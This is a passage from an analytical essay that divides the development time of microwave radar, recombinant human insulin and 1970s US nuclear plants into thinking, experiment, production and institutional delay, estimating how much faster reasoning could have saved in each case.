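The longest stage came after the contract. Davenport remembered that the manufacturers, General Electric and Westinghouse, had orders to copy the laboratory's set exactly: "Don't change a thing." But a secret progress report from August 1943, reproduced by the New Jersey museum InfoAge as *Radio Set SCR-584*, shows that the Army approved revised requirements in December 1942, almost nine months after the contract. Engineers then found unwanted oscillations in the receivers from General Electric's plant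 and asked for an extra resistor to stop them.

Tests of the first production sets were still going on that August, and the Army's laboratory recommended checking one new set from each manufacturer every month until November. It also planned to run one version for 5,000 hours at eight hours a day, which would have taken 625 days. The test would have ended at about the same time as the war in Europe, so the Army could not wait for the result.

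The Army had hoped to introduce the SCR-584 in late 1943, but administrative problems delayed deliveries to the front. It first used the radar in combat in early 1944 at Anzio, Italy, where the Germans had learned to jam the older SCR-268, according to the Science Museum Group's *Aerial assembly and pedestal from SCR 584 tracking radar, c.1944*. This was 33 months after the prototype had tracked a plane. Davenport recalled that two batteries using the new radar shot down nine of twelve attacking aircraft.

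A simpler microwave radar reached action much sooner than the SCR-584. The Royal Navy's Type 271, whose operators turned the aerial by hand, went to sea in March 1941. That November, 21 months after the first magnetron ran, it helped a British corvette sink a submarine. The SCR-584 took 48 months to reach action. Watson-Watt's rule seems to have worked again for the Type 271, but it worked less well for guns. British and Canadian engineers designed a simpler gun-laying radar that they hoped to have in service by 1942, though it proved harder to use in the field than the SCR-584. In 1944 the Army rushed many SCR-584s to England to help defend against V-1 flying bombs.

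Even the better radar depended on the equipment used with it and the skill of its users. Gunners on the English coast used the SCR-584 with new gun computers and shells that exploded near a target. They destroyed 17 percent of the flying bombs that entered their zone in the first week after the guns moved to the coast, and 74 percent in the last week of August 1944. The radar's design had not changed in those weeks, so the improvement must have come from practice, more equipment and better use of the radar, computers and shells together.

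### The division

For detection by radio echo, the count starts with the Navy's observation in September 1922 and stops at the outbreak of war in September 1939, 204 months later:

| Stretch | Months | What the work was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| September 1922 – October 1926 | 49 | Better valves and pulse ranging, or official interest |
| October 1926 – January 1931 | 51 | The idea of finding ships or aircraft with pulses, or a reason to want it |
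| January 1931 – February 1935 | 49 | A calculation like Wilkins's, or anyone's attention to the problem |
| February – December 1935 | 10 | Tests (at least 6), design and money |
| December 1935 – August 1937 | 20 | Building the first stations (at least 10), making them work, approvals |
| August 1937 – September 1939 | 25 | Building the rest of the chain (at least 21), approvals |

In the estimates below, the wait for better valves before 1926 counts as possible experiment time because other engineers had to develop and test the valves. The high estimate for thinking time includes all 100 months from October 1926 to the Daventry test and up to 7 months of design afterwards. For the SCR-584, it includes up to 2 months for redesigning the magnetron, 4 for the first prototype, 3 for the truck version and 2 for production drawings.

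| Months on the critical path (own estimate) | Echo detection from 1922 | Echo detection from Daventry | Microwave radar from the magnetron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 0–107 | 0–7 | 1–11 |
| Experiment | 6–69 | 6–20 | 10–26 |
| Production | 31–45 | 31–45 | 14–22 |
| Institutional | 0–165 | 0–16 | 2–13 |
| Actual total | 204 | 55 | 48 |
| Amdahl ceiling for thinking | 1.0–2.1 | 1.0–1.15 | 1.02–1.30 |

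Once the Air Ministry was paying for the work, instant thinking could have brought Chain Home forward by seven months at most. For the SCR-584, the limit is eleven months, which would have put it in the field in March 1943. When the lead time is counted from 1922, the possible saving ranges widely, almost entirely because of the hundred months before Daventry. Better thinkers might have halved the lead time if the missing step was an idea, but they would have saved very little time if that idea had met the same reception as Taylor's letter and Butement's proposal.

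## Where did the years go in the development of recombinant insulin?

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, such as a human gene and a plasmid (a small loop of DNA found in bacteria). Bacteria that take up the altered plasmid copy it whenever they divide, and they may also make the protein that the added gene encodes.

Insulin was an obvious product to try. Diabetics then depended on insulin from pigs and cattle, and one pound required 23,500 animals, according to a company history by Genentech. Johnson, who ran research at Eli Lilly, the main American producer, writes in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* that the American supply of pancreas glands fell sharply between 1970 and 1975 while the number of diabetics on insulin grew by 5 or 6 percent a year. Lilly was already looking for alternatives, so recombinant insulin had a rich customer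 from the start, unlike radar in the 1920s.

The idea of using bacteria to make hormones came before the method. Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student, put it in a research proposal in November 1969, as the historian Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer planned their gene-splicing experiment at a conference in Hawaii in November 1972. It relied on a simple technique for joining DNA that Janet Mertz and Ronald Davis had just published. By March 1973 they had bacteria copying a plasmid made from two others. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Lilly's human insulin 115 months later, on 28 October 1982.

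### The moratorium and the safety rules

The next experiment was quick. In the summer of 1973 John Morrow, another Stanford student, suggested splicing frog DNA into a plasmid. By October he, Boyer and Cohen had shown that bacteria would copy the frog DNA and transcribe it into RNA, the first step towards making a protein. By the spring of 1974 a New York Times article had already raised the possibility of bacteria that made insulin for diabetics.

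Some biologists worried that bacteria carrying recombinant DNA might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. On 26 July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new resistance genes or joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids. They asked only for caution with other animal DNA, so their request did not rule out work on insulin. Johnson reports that Lilly halted its recombinant DNA work anyway.

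The pause ended in February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and most agreed that research could resume under safety rules. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most such research, adopted the conference's draft as interim rules the day the conference closed. The NIH issued its full guidelines in June 1976. The pause lasted seven months, though Johnson calls the whole period a two-year moratorium.

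The guidelines specified the type of laboratory each experiment required. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels, from P1, which required ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required P4, and very few laboratories met that standard.

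It isn't clear how much of those two years insulin lost. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who later served on the NIH's advisory committee, estimates that Asilomar and the committee set recombinant DNA research back by two or three years at most. He gives the figure in his foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time. The National Library of Medicine says only that the moratorium slowed progress "briefly". Some of the delay may not have held insulin up, because chemists were still developing the fast method of making DNA that the winning team would use. Boyer and his collaborators did not report until 1976 that a short piece of synthetic DNA worked inside bacteria.

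### Three teams and one set of rules

Three American groups then raced to make insulin in bacteria, and the rules affected each differently. By 1977 Lilly had contracts with two research teams using different methods, according to NSF's *Biotech Pioneers*. Lilly was backing rival routes, much as Nelson had recommended to the US Air Force.

At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Axel Ullrich was trying to clone the rat insulin gene, work that did not require a P4 laboratory. In January 1977 he heard that the NIH's committee had approved a new and better plasmid, pBR322, and started using it. But the rules also required the NIH's director to certify a plasmid, and he had not yet certified pBR322. The team learned this on 4 February, carried on, and confirmed on 2 March that it had the gene. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. The NIH certified an older, technically inferior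 plasmid on 18 April, the team submitted a paper describing work with it on 9 May, and UCSF announced the result on 23 May.

If Ullrich repeated the work, the rules delayed the announcement by less than twelve weeks, but he may not have repeated all of it. In 1995 a federal judge in a patent case found that the published data came from the forbidden clones, partly because several DNA fragments in the paper started and stopped at exactly the same points as the earlier ones. The university was appealing when Cook-Deegan wrote his account. If the judge was right, the team had kept the DNA and lost hardly any scientific time. The rules had also slowed UCSF before the incident. The head of the department testified that his scientists had put off experiments while they waited for a better plasmid.

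Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard had more trouble getting laboratory space. The city of Cambridge banned all recombinant DNA research until early 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race Recombining DNA* (1978) reports that Gilbert then spent a year in a P3 laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because Harvard's was unfinished. By July 1978 his group had bacteria that made a precursor of rat insulin.

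The team needed P4 containment to work on the human gene, and found it at Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment. Gilbert recalls in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert* that they flew over with "a laboratory in a kit" and worked there for a month. They thought they had isolated the human gene, but back home they found that it was the rat gene again, as he explains in the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert*. Traces of rat DNA from earlier experiments had contaminated the glass plates they brought. Harvard's biohazards officer later told researchers to clean their glassware in acid, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry It Sort of Leaked* (1978).

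The safety rules made the contamination of the plates far harder to recover from, though they did not cause it. A team working at home could have washed its glassware and tried again within weeks, but Gilbert's team had used up its month. Still, The Harvard Crimson dates the contamination to August 1978, so even a success would probably have come too late to win by much, if at all.

The third team avoided the natural gene. Boyer had founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976, and he didn't want to work in a P4 laboratory. In February 1977 he approached Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles about building an insulin gene chemically. Biochemists already knew the order of insulin's 51 amino acids, so they could work out a DNA sequence that would encode it. The rules were mainly meant to contain unknown human or viral DNA, and a gene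 built this way had none. Riggs later said that the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan."

The team practised on somatostatin, a hormone with only 14 amino acids, and announced success in December 1977. Insulin was harder because it has two chains. The chemists made a gene for each, put the genes into separate bacteria, purified the products and joined them. Genentech's own laboratory wasn't ready, so David Goeddel and Dennis Kleid commuted to City of Hope, where one worked early and the other at night to keep the experiment going around the clock. The team had human insulin in August 1978. Genentech gives the date as the 21st, while *Research, Development, Production, and Safety of Biosynthetic Human Insulin*, by Chance and Frank, gives it as the 24th. The first batch weighed about 20 billionths of a gram.

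The team was small even by the standards of the period. Time's *With a little help from E. coli* describes two groups of five. Extra shifts shortened the wait for experiments, but there is little sign that a shortage of people to think about the work delayed it.

Genentech, the least regulated of the three teams, won the race, but the teams differed in too many other ways to tell how much of its lead came from the rules. The Institute of Medicine's *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) attributes the result to incentives and focus. According to Kleid, Genentech would have gone out of business if it had failed, whereas the university scientists had other research and careers to think about. The NIH's guidelines bound only researchers with federal money, although private laboratories generally followed them. Gilbert was also unlucky with his plates.

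The NIH began relaxing its rules in late 1978. If a team had waited until January 1979 to start on the natural human gene, and had then needed three months to a year to get insulin out of bacteria, it would have finished between April 1979 and January 1980, 8 to 17 months after Genentech. Choosing the synthetic gene therefore saved roughly that much time, and in this case reasoning removed institutional delay.

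### From 20 billionths of a gram to a factory

Lilly signed a contract with Genentech on 25 August 1978. The bacteria still made far too little insulin, and Genentech reports that its scientists spent about two more years raising the yield fiftyfold, mainly by finding a stronger genetic switch to turn on production.

In the meantime, the guidelines limited production by allowing no more than 10 litres of recombinant bacteria at a time. Johnson explains that the figure came from what ordinary laboratory centrifuges could handle, and that nobody had suggested a larger volume of a safe organism was more dangerous. In mid-1979, repeated 10-litre batches at both companies yielded a few milligrams of insulin, enough to test on rabbits.

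Lilly asked for an exception to the volume limit in June 1979. The NIH's committee recommended it in September, and on 5 October the company got permission for 150 litres. By 7 December it had insulin crystals from its first sizeable batch. Since that batch took only two months, the four-month wait for permission probably delayed the project. The limit may also have slowed the work before June, but that is harder to judge because Lilly and Genentech were still improving the process for joining the chains.

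Fear of the new technology also affected the design of the process. Chance and Frank, who both worked at Lilly, give several reasons for growing the two chains separately. One was that neither chain was active on its own, so bacteria that escaped could not produce working insulin in somebody's gut. In 1986 Lilly switched to a process that made human proinsulin, the natural precursor, and needed fewer steps.

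By May 1980 Lilly had made more than a gram of insulin in two lots, one in Indianapolis for laboratory and animal tests and the other in England for the first human trials. It got permission for 2,000-litre vessels the same year and built plants in Indianapolis and Liverpool. The first 40,000-litre run finished on 9 July 1981. Production took up much less of the total time than it had for the atomic bomb, partly because Lilly already knew how to grow microbes in large tanks and purify insulin, and partly because it built the plants during the clinical trials.

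### Clinical trials and the five-month review

Healthy volunteers at Guy's Hospital in London received the first injections on 15 July 1980. Diabetics in several European countries followed within weeks, and American trials began later. Lilly filed its application with the FDA on 14 May 1982, 22 months after the first injection.

Those 22 months are mostly experiment time, because the trials had to last long enough for problems to appear. In one study, researchers switched 121 of 243 patients from animal insulin to the new product after a month of observation, then checked their doses and blood sugar over the next three months. Researchers also had to find out whether traces of bacterial protein would provoke an immune reaction. Lilly had already used 12 laboratory tests to show that its product was human insulin, but neither those tests nor reasoning could have shown how patients' immune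 systems would respond after a year. Johnson reports that researchers found no change in the relevant antibodies in patients treated for more than a year.

The FDA's review, by contrast, was mainly institutional delay, and it took five and a half months. Henry Miller, who describes himself as the medical reviewer and head of the evaluation team, gave the best-known account of it. In an article for the Cato Institute, he puts the average approval time for new drugs at the time at 30.5 months. At that pace, Lilly would have waited until late November 1984.

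Miller writes that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months. His supervisor refused, saying people would accuse them of rushing if anything went wrong. A month later the supervisor went on holiday, and Miller took the papers to the division director, who signed them.

Miller's story supports his criticism of later drug regulation, so it needs checking. Junod (2007), the FDA's historian, confirms the filing and approval dates and that the division director, Sol Sobel, signed the letter. But she names Sobel, Yuan-Yuan Chiu and John Gueriguian as the most active reviewers and does not mention Miller or the reluctant supervisor. The five months are therefore well established, while the claim that one of them was wasted rests on Miller's recollection.

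Junod's account also helps explain the speed of the approval. The FDA treated the product as an entirely new drug and required a full application, although the molecule was identical to human insulin. But much of the groundwork was done before the filing. FDA and Lilly scientists had worked together on contamination and other production problems, and the agency had sponsored a conference on the new insulins in June 1980. Chance and Frank add that it hired extra staff in the relevant division because it expected more such applications. The reviewers learned about the product while the trials ran, so this didn't delay approval. The 30.5-month average also covers drugs much less familiar than insulin.

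### The division

Working backwards from approval gives eight stretches:

| Stretch | Months | What the work was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| March 1973 – July 1974 | 16 | Tests with animal DNA (at least 3), a plan for making a drug, or someone to pursue it |
| July 1974 – July 1976 | 24 | The moratorium and safety rules, or better methods of making and splicing DNA |
| July 1976 – February 1977 | 7 | A choice of route and partners |
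| February 1977 – August 1978 | 18 | Making the genes and getting them to work (at least 12), design, money |
| August 1978 – October 1979 | 14 | Permission for larger batches (at least 4), better yields and processing |
| October 1979 – July 1980 | 9 | Enough insulin for trials (at least 4), laboratory and animal tests (at least 2) |
| July 1980 – May 1982 | 22 | Clinical trials (at least 7), full-scale plants |
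| May – October 1982 | 5 | FDA review |

The high estimate for clinical trials includes all 22 months. The low estimate includes only 7 because Lilly may have been unable to file without data from its large plant, which did not complete a run until July 1981.

Safety rules account for between 4 and 38 months of the total. The low figure covers only the wait for permission in 1979. Reaching the high figure requires adding the whole period from Berg's letter to the guidelines, and assuming that the 10-litre limit delayed Lilly from the day it signed the contract. The high figure is slightly above the upper end of Walters's estimate for the whole field.

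The high estimate for thinking includes 26 months before Boyer approached City of Hope, when the missing step might have been a clear plan. It also includes 15 later months: 4 for designing the genes, 4 for working out the production process, 3 for analysing the trials and 4 for Miller's team to read the application. The time spent reading the application could equally count as institutional delay.

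| Months on the critical path (own estimate) | From gene splicing, March 1973 | From the synthetic-gene plan, February 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 0–41 | 0–15 |
| Experiment | 24–95 | 21–55 |
| Production | 4–19 | 4–19 |
| Institutional | 5–65 | 5–21 |
| Actual total | 115 | 68 |
| Amdahl ceiling for thinking | 1.0–1.55 | 1.0–1.28 |

Once Boyer had his plan, experiments took at least 21 and perhaps as many as 55 of the remaining 68 months. If all the thinking after February 1977 had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as it did, American diabetics could have had the new insulin at most 15 months sooner, in July 1981.

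## Why did American nuclear plants take so much longer to build in the 1970s and 1980s?

Unlike the atomic bomb, microwave radar and recombinant insulin, the nuclear plants that American utilities ordered in 1970 used technology that already worked. Commercial reactors had been running for about ten years, and by 1967 utilities were ordering more than 30 a year. Yet the time it took to plan, license and build a plant grew from six or seven years in the late 1960s to ten or eleven in the late 1970s, according to *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report.

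Reactors got larger, and larger plants generally take longer to build. The average capacity was 604 megawatts for reactors completed in 1970 and 1,105 megawatts for those due in 1983.

A utility first spent at least a year choosing a site and a supplier and preparing its application. Licensing began when the regulator accepted the application and ended when it issued a construction permit. (The regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission, or AEC, until 1975 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, after that.) Licensing took an average of 10 months for permits issued in 1967 and about 30 months by the late 1970s. Construction took about five years for reactors completed in the early 1970s and was expected to take seven and a half for those due next. So construction time grew by roughly 30 months and licensing time by roughly 20.

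Even seven and a half years was optimistic for building a reactor. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from the Washington think tank IFP, reports that the shortest construction time rose from four years in the late 1960s to eight in the mid-1970s, and that three quarters of reactors took 10 to 15 years.

### The Congressional Budget Office's division

Ehrlich treated a reactor as a product that needs labour, materials, management, financing and government approval. When a project slipped, he looked for the missing input. He defined delay as the time between a target date and the actual or newly expected date. The NRC set the targets for licensing. For construction, he used the fuel-loading date that the utility was planning at the time it received its permit, which he assumed was the earliest feasible date. He took his information from NRC records and phoned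 the utilities or the NRC when an entry was unclear.

Ehrlich's licensing sample consisted of 24 projects that received permits between July 1974 and December 1977, although one of his tables gives July 1975 as the start. On average, they overran a 21-month target by 10 months. Questions about the basic reactor design, often about emergency cooling, delayed eight projects. Questions about geology and earthquakes delayed seven, those about radiation containment delayed six, and public participation delayed six. Ehrlich could not divide the ten months exactly because several causes often acted at once. He estimated about six months for safety and environmental questions and about six for public participation. The two estimates overlap because objectors could prolong the regulator's own review.

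The construction sample was larger, with 84 reactors that had permits in August 1977. Sixteen had no reported delay, but delays across all 84 totaled 2,189 months, an average of 26 months per reactor.

| Cause of construction delay | Months per reactor | Share of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 7.1 | 27% |
| Financing | 5.0 | 19% |
| Public sector | 5.0 | 19% |
| Project management | 4.7 | 18% |
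| Labour | 1.0 | 4% |
| Materials | 1.0 | 4% |
| Unknown | 2.3 | 9% |

The two largest causes came from the economic troubles of the mid-1970s. After energy prices jumped, customers used less electricity than utilities had predicted, and investors became reluctant to lend. Between September and November 1974, financial problems delayed at least 19 reactors at 11 sites. Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, quotes a 1974 government report's count of 70 reactors deferred and nine cancelled by the end of September.

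The NRC accounted for only 173 of the 2,189 months, or 8 percent. Most of the other public-sector delay came from courts and referendums. In 1976, for example, Missouri voters stopped utilities from charging customers for plants still under construction, and the Union Electric Company deferred two reactors at Callaway. Ehrlich classified this delay as public-sector, although the reactors were deferred for lack of money.

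Combining licensing and construction, he concluded that better regulation could address about a third of all delay, worth 12 to 18 months per reactor.

Ehrlich warned that one delay could mask another. The utility building the Catawba reactors postponed them because it was short of money, but the NRC's review of their emergency cooling would have delayed them anyway. At Waterford, the NRC argued that the utility had deliberately prolonged the safety review while it waited for better terms in an antitrust dispute. One cause of delay could also lead to another. For example, uncertainty about future rules may have frightened investors, and design changes may have made parts arrive late.

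Measuring delay against targets also understates how much licensing slowed. The 21-month licensing target was already about twice the 1967 average review time, so roughly half of the growth in licensing time was planned and did not count as delay.

### The Electric Power Research Institute's answer

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation funded by utilities, reached a very different result in a study of 26 nuclear projects. A 1983 trade-press article, *Study finds declining construction leadtimes for nukes being built*, reports that EPRI attributed 50 percent of construction delay to the "regulatory ratchet", the repeated tightening of requirements. It attributed another 22 percent to deliberate delays and 20 percent to problems with labour and the delivery of materials. After adjusting for deliberate delays, EPRI found that construction times had stopped growing.

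That last finding depends on how the plants are grouped. Other studies grouped them by the year they were finished, so a plant permitted in 1970 that took 15 years would raise the average for 1985. EPRI grouped them by the year of the permit, which compares plants that started under similar rules. But many plants with recent permits were unfinished in 1983, so their construction times were partly forecasts. *Nuclear construction lead times*, an article about the same project, acknowledges that most of the uncertainty about a finishing date remains until the last phase of construction. The 26 months of slippage in the CBO's sample also suggest that such forecasts tended to be too short.

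The CBO had separately examined six reactors that were almost finished, and their delays look more like EPRI's:

| Cause of construction delay | CBO, 84 reactors | CBO, six nearly finished | EPRI, 26 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation or public sector | 19% | 10% | 50% |
| Project management | 18% | 30% | set aside |
| Labour and materials | 8% | 20% | 20% |
| Finance, demand or deliberate delay | 46% | 8% | 22% |
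| Unknown or other | 9% | 32% | 8% |

The CBO's figures give a lot of weight to the slump of 1974 and 1975 and little to the problems of finishing a plant, because the 84 reactors were on average only 27 percent complete. Utilities short of money or customers usually postpone plants they have hardly begun, while trouble with workers, parts and designs comes later. EPRI's projects were probably further along, since its study came out almost six years after the CBO's data ended.

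The two studies also defined their categories differently. If a new fire rule forces engineers to move a pipe, the time spent redesigning everything around it could count as either regulation or project management. Ehrlich judged that the delays he classed as project management were unrelated to the NRC, but he was often working from brief descriptions. If regulation had caused all of those delays, its share would be 37 percent for the 84 reactors. For the six nearly finished ones, it would be 40 percent of the total delay, or 59 percent of the delay with a known cause. Differences in definition and in how far the plants had progressed could explain most of the gap between the studies, although six reactors are a very small sample.

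The studies' results probably also differ because they used different baselines. A utility that expected new rules in 1976 might have allowed eight years for construction instead of six. If it met that target, the CBO's method would record no delay. EPRI compared construction times across permit years, so it could detect the extra two years. EPRI also excluded management delays, which makes every remaining share larger. The CBO's data ended 19 months before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which led to many new requirements.

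EPRI's baseline is better for explaining why plants took longer to build than they used to, because longer target schedules are part of that increase. The CBO's figures are more useful for explaining why utilities missed their own schedules in the mid-1970s.

Regulation appears even less important in earlier data. *Reasons for Delay in Powerplant Licensing and Construction* (Messing, 1978) compiled government surveys of utilities for an environmental group. For nuclear plants due in 1973, utilities reported 84 plant-months of delay from poor labour productivity, 68 from late equipment, 23 from changes in regulation and 9 from legal challenges. William Doub, an AEC commissioner, said that even tripling the regulatory figure would do little to close the gap. However, the utilities reported the causes themselves, and Messing points out that they blamed unproductive workers rather than unproductive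 managers.

In 1973 the AEC gave a broader list of causes for the rising cost of plants, quoted in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* (Davis, 2019). It included changing regulatory procedures, slow licensing, late equipment, scarce and less productive labour, inflation, and extra safety and environmental requirements. Many of these also affected other power stations. The AEC estimated that year that a nuclear plant took 7.5 years to build, only about a year and a half longer than a coal or oil plant of similar capacity.

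### Court rulings, state governments and Three Mile Island

In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the Atomic Energy Commission itself had to assess the full environmental impact of reactors, including those already in the licensing process. Davis reports that major licensing stopped for 17 months, until May 1972, and that 65 applications for 97 reactors were in the queue at the start of 1972.

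*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) calculates that construction permit reviews averaged 14 months if they finished before the ruling, 40 months if they were under way at the time, and 33 months if they began afterwards. But review times were already rising in the late 1960s, so the ruling can't explain the whole increase. Doub's account of the backlog also mentions a rush of orders, more public objections and the technical problems of larger reactors.

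State governments also took part in many of these cases. Benson counted the documents each state filed and found that an increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between plants) went with a 9 to 10 percent longer licensing period and total lead time. He compared only plants whose proceedings began in the same year, so the general rise in lead times can't explain the result. He does not claim that the filings caused the delay, and it is also plausible that longer cases led to more filings because they gave states more time to file.

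The accident at Three Mile Island delayed American plants further. The NRC moved its staff onto the investigation and paused licensing until February 1980. IFP cites an estimate that the resulting safety changes raised a new plant's labour costs by 10 percent and its materials costs by 15 percent. Studies disagree about whether the accident lengthened construction worldwide, but it came too late to explain the growth that the CBO had measured. Orders had also collapsed before the accident, and utilities never completed any of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

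### Were the new rules worth the time?

Some of the new rules corrected serious mistakes. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay, near California's San Andreas fault. Tornado standards came only after an application to build where tornadoes were common. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant led to stricter fire rules, which the CBO expected to cost about $1 million per reactor.

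Members of the public also found real problems. Ehrlich credits objectors with first raising doubts about whether emergency cooling was reliable and about nuclear fuel that became denser and shrank in use. In an earlier study that Benson summarises, Linda Cohen found that hearings with objections about accident safety took 11 months longer than others, while objections about procedure had no clear effect on length. She concluded that delays came mainly from the regulator's uncertainty about safety rather than from stalling by opponents.

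Benson looked for evidence that the extra time made plants safer. Using safety events that plants reported from 1984 onwards, he found that a 1 percent longer operating-licence review was associated with 0.4 percent fewer events a month. If the relationship held over a large range, doubling the length of the review would reduce reported events by about a quarter.

This is some of the best evidence for the rules, but it isn't conclusive. The events were mostly minor, and a plant with few of them could still have a serious accident. The length of a review is also a poor measure of its thoroughness. Ehrlich explains that the NRC usually timed its operating-licence review to finish when construction did, so a slowly built plant would have a long review even if nobody studied it more closely. Slow builders may also have been more careful, which could itself have reduced the number of events.

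The case that regulation caused delays is strongest for changes during construction and for paperwork. The number of regulatory guides describing acceptable designs and practices rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. IFP quotes an account from the Diablo Canyon plant in California, where builders found thousands of places in which one component obstructed another. At an ordinary power station they would have moved something and carried on, but here they had to record each conflict, send it to an engineer and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing while the crew packed up and worked elsewhere.

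The reinforcing steel in nuclear-grade concrete can be the same material that builders use in ordinary concrete, but it requires far more testing and documentation. Some of that paperwork may catch faulty parts, but IFP quotes an expert who believes that reactor design, training and maintenance do much more for safety.

So the rules included both useful lessons and expensive procedures, and neither the CBO's 19 percent nor EPRI's 50 percent separates them. Even a sound rule could come at a bad time, because adding a fire barrier to a half-built plant costs far more than adding it to a drawing.

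### Building before the design was finished

Regulators allowed utilities to start building with only a preliminary design. According to Ehrlich, engineers had designed only 30 to 35 percent of a reactor when the NRC reviewed it for a construction permit, and worked out the rest while builders were on site. This let construction begin sooner, but a late design change could force crews to tear out finished work.

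Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* that indirect costs, especially engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the rise in the cost of one common type of plant between 1976 and 1987. The engineers who compiled the cost data blamed new regulations and the industry's reaction to them, but also rework and too little time between engineering and construction. These figures measure cost and can't be converted into months, but they suggest that the work of designing, checking and coordinating a plant grew much faster than the equipment inside it.

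According to IFP, a 1980 study of workers at nuclear sites found that each worker lost about 11 hours a week waiting for tools and materials, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and almost 6 hours redoing work.

Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, modelled why a median plant of 1987 took 98 months to build when a well-run one took 72. They attribute about 8 of the 26 extra months to low productivity, 8 to rework and 9 to late supplies. They hold equipment suppliers responsible for 40 percent of the overrun, designers and managers for 28 percent, construction subcontractors for 19 percent and the regulator for 13 percent.

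Their figure for suppliers is weaker than it looks because the model calculates the effects of productivity and rework, then assigns whatever remains to late supplies. Any delay from a cause it omits, such as a lawsuit or a shortage of money, would be counted as late supplies. They also blame the regulator for all the rework caused by starting with an incomplete design, even though the utilities chose to start. Forsyth and colleagues describe the model as a stylised exercise, and it is more useful for seeing how rework spreads through a project than for deciding who was at fault.

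### The French comparison

France built 58 reactors between 1970 and 2000, taking on average 2.6 years less per reactor than American builders did. According to Benson's *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022), France had one reactor supplier, Framatome, and one national utility, EDF, which did its own engineering. The United States, by contrast, had four main suppliers, and about 20 engineering firms adapted their designs for different utilities.

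EDF also resisted changing a design during construction. Its chief executive recalled that when an engineer had a good idea, the company filed it for the next series and left the current one unchanged. American utilities could not have followed this policy consistently, because regulators required some changes to plants already under construction.

Using standard reactor designs was not enough to solve the problem in the United States. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the four American designs with the most installed capacity and found that costs rose as utilities built more plants of each design. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Utilities still had to adapt each standard reactor to a different site, work with a different engineering firm and meet newer rules.

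France was also more centralised, which may have limited local opposition. Benson compared reactors around the world and found that an increase of one standard deviation in the power of regional governments was associated with about 9.5 percent longer construction, or eight months for a typical large reactor. The relationship disappeared when he compared only reactors of the same model. France differed from the United States in industry, regulation and politics, so nobody can say how much of the 2.6 years came from standard designs.

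In the 1990s the United States introduced a single licence for construction and operation that required applicants to specify the design in full. Builders of the Vogtle reactors in Georgia used this system, but Jacopo Buongiorno of MIT still blames part of the trouble there on a rush to build before the detailed design was ready. Each change on site also needed more approvals than before, because regulators had already approved the design.

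### What better reasoning could have removed

Falling demand for electricity was the largest cause of delay in the CBO's sample. A utility with a perfect forecast would have avoided this delay by ordering its plant later or not at all. Better reasoning would therefore have removed the recorded delay without finishing the plant or supplying electricity any sooner. EPRI found no correlation between the accuracy of a utility's forecasts and how long its plants took to build.

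Better analysis of sites might have saved more time. Ehrlich lists reactors at five sites where the discovery of geological faults caused an average delay of over a year. At four of these sites, an earlier review could have used earthquake data that already existed. At the fifth, Diablo Canyon, a nearly complete reactor stood idle while regulators reconsidered a fault two miles away. Nobody had run the tests that revealed this fault when the plant received its construction permits, and further analysis of the older data would not have been a reliable substitute.

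Faster safety reviews would have helped only if other reviews had also become faster. When several utilities adopted one standard plant, the NRC needed 2.5 person-years per application for the safety review instead of 10. But Ehrlich expected standard designs to save 12 to 18 months only if the environmental and other parallel reviews also became shorter.

Regulators would also accept calculation only up to a point. In 1974 they adopted the Rasmussen Report, a large study that estimated the probability of reactor accidents, but they withdrew their support in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident. Better thinkers might have produced a more accurate estimate, but regulators would still have wanted evidence from tests and operating plants before relaxing the rules.

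A typical plant of the late 1970s took 12 months to plan, 30 to license and 90 to build. The rough high estimate for thinking includes all of the planning, 24 months of the licensing and 7 months of the construction. The licensing figure assumes that at least 6 months went to hearings and duplicate reviews. The construction figure covers time when builders may have been waiting for new designs because of project-management problems and NRC changes. The rough low estimate for institutional delay consists of the 6 months of hearings and reviews, 12 months for weak demand and financing, and 3 for courts and referendums.

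| Months on the critical path (own estimate) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 3 | 43 |
| Experiment | 0 | 12 |
| Production | 60 | 75 |
| Institutional | 21 | 58 |
| Actual total | 132 | 132 |
| Amdahl ceiling for thinking | 1.02 | 1.48 |

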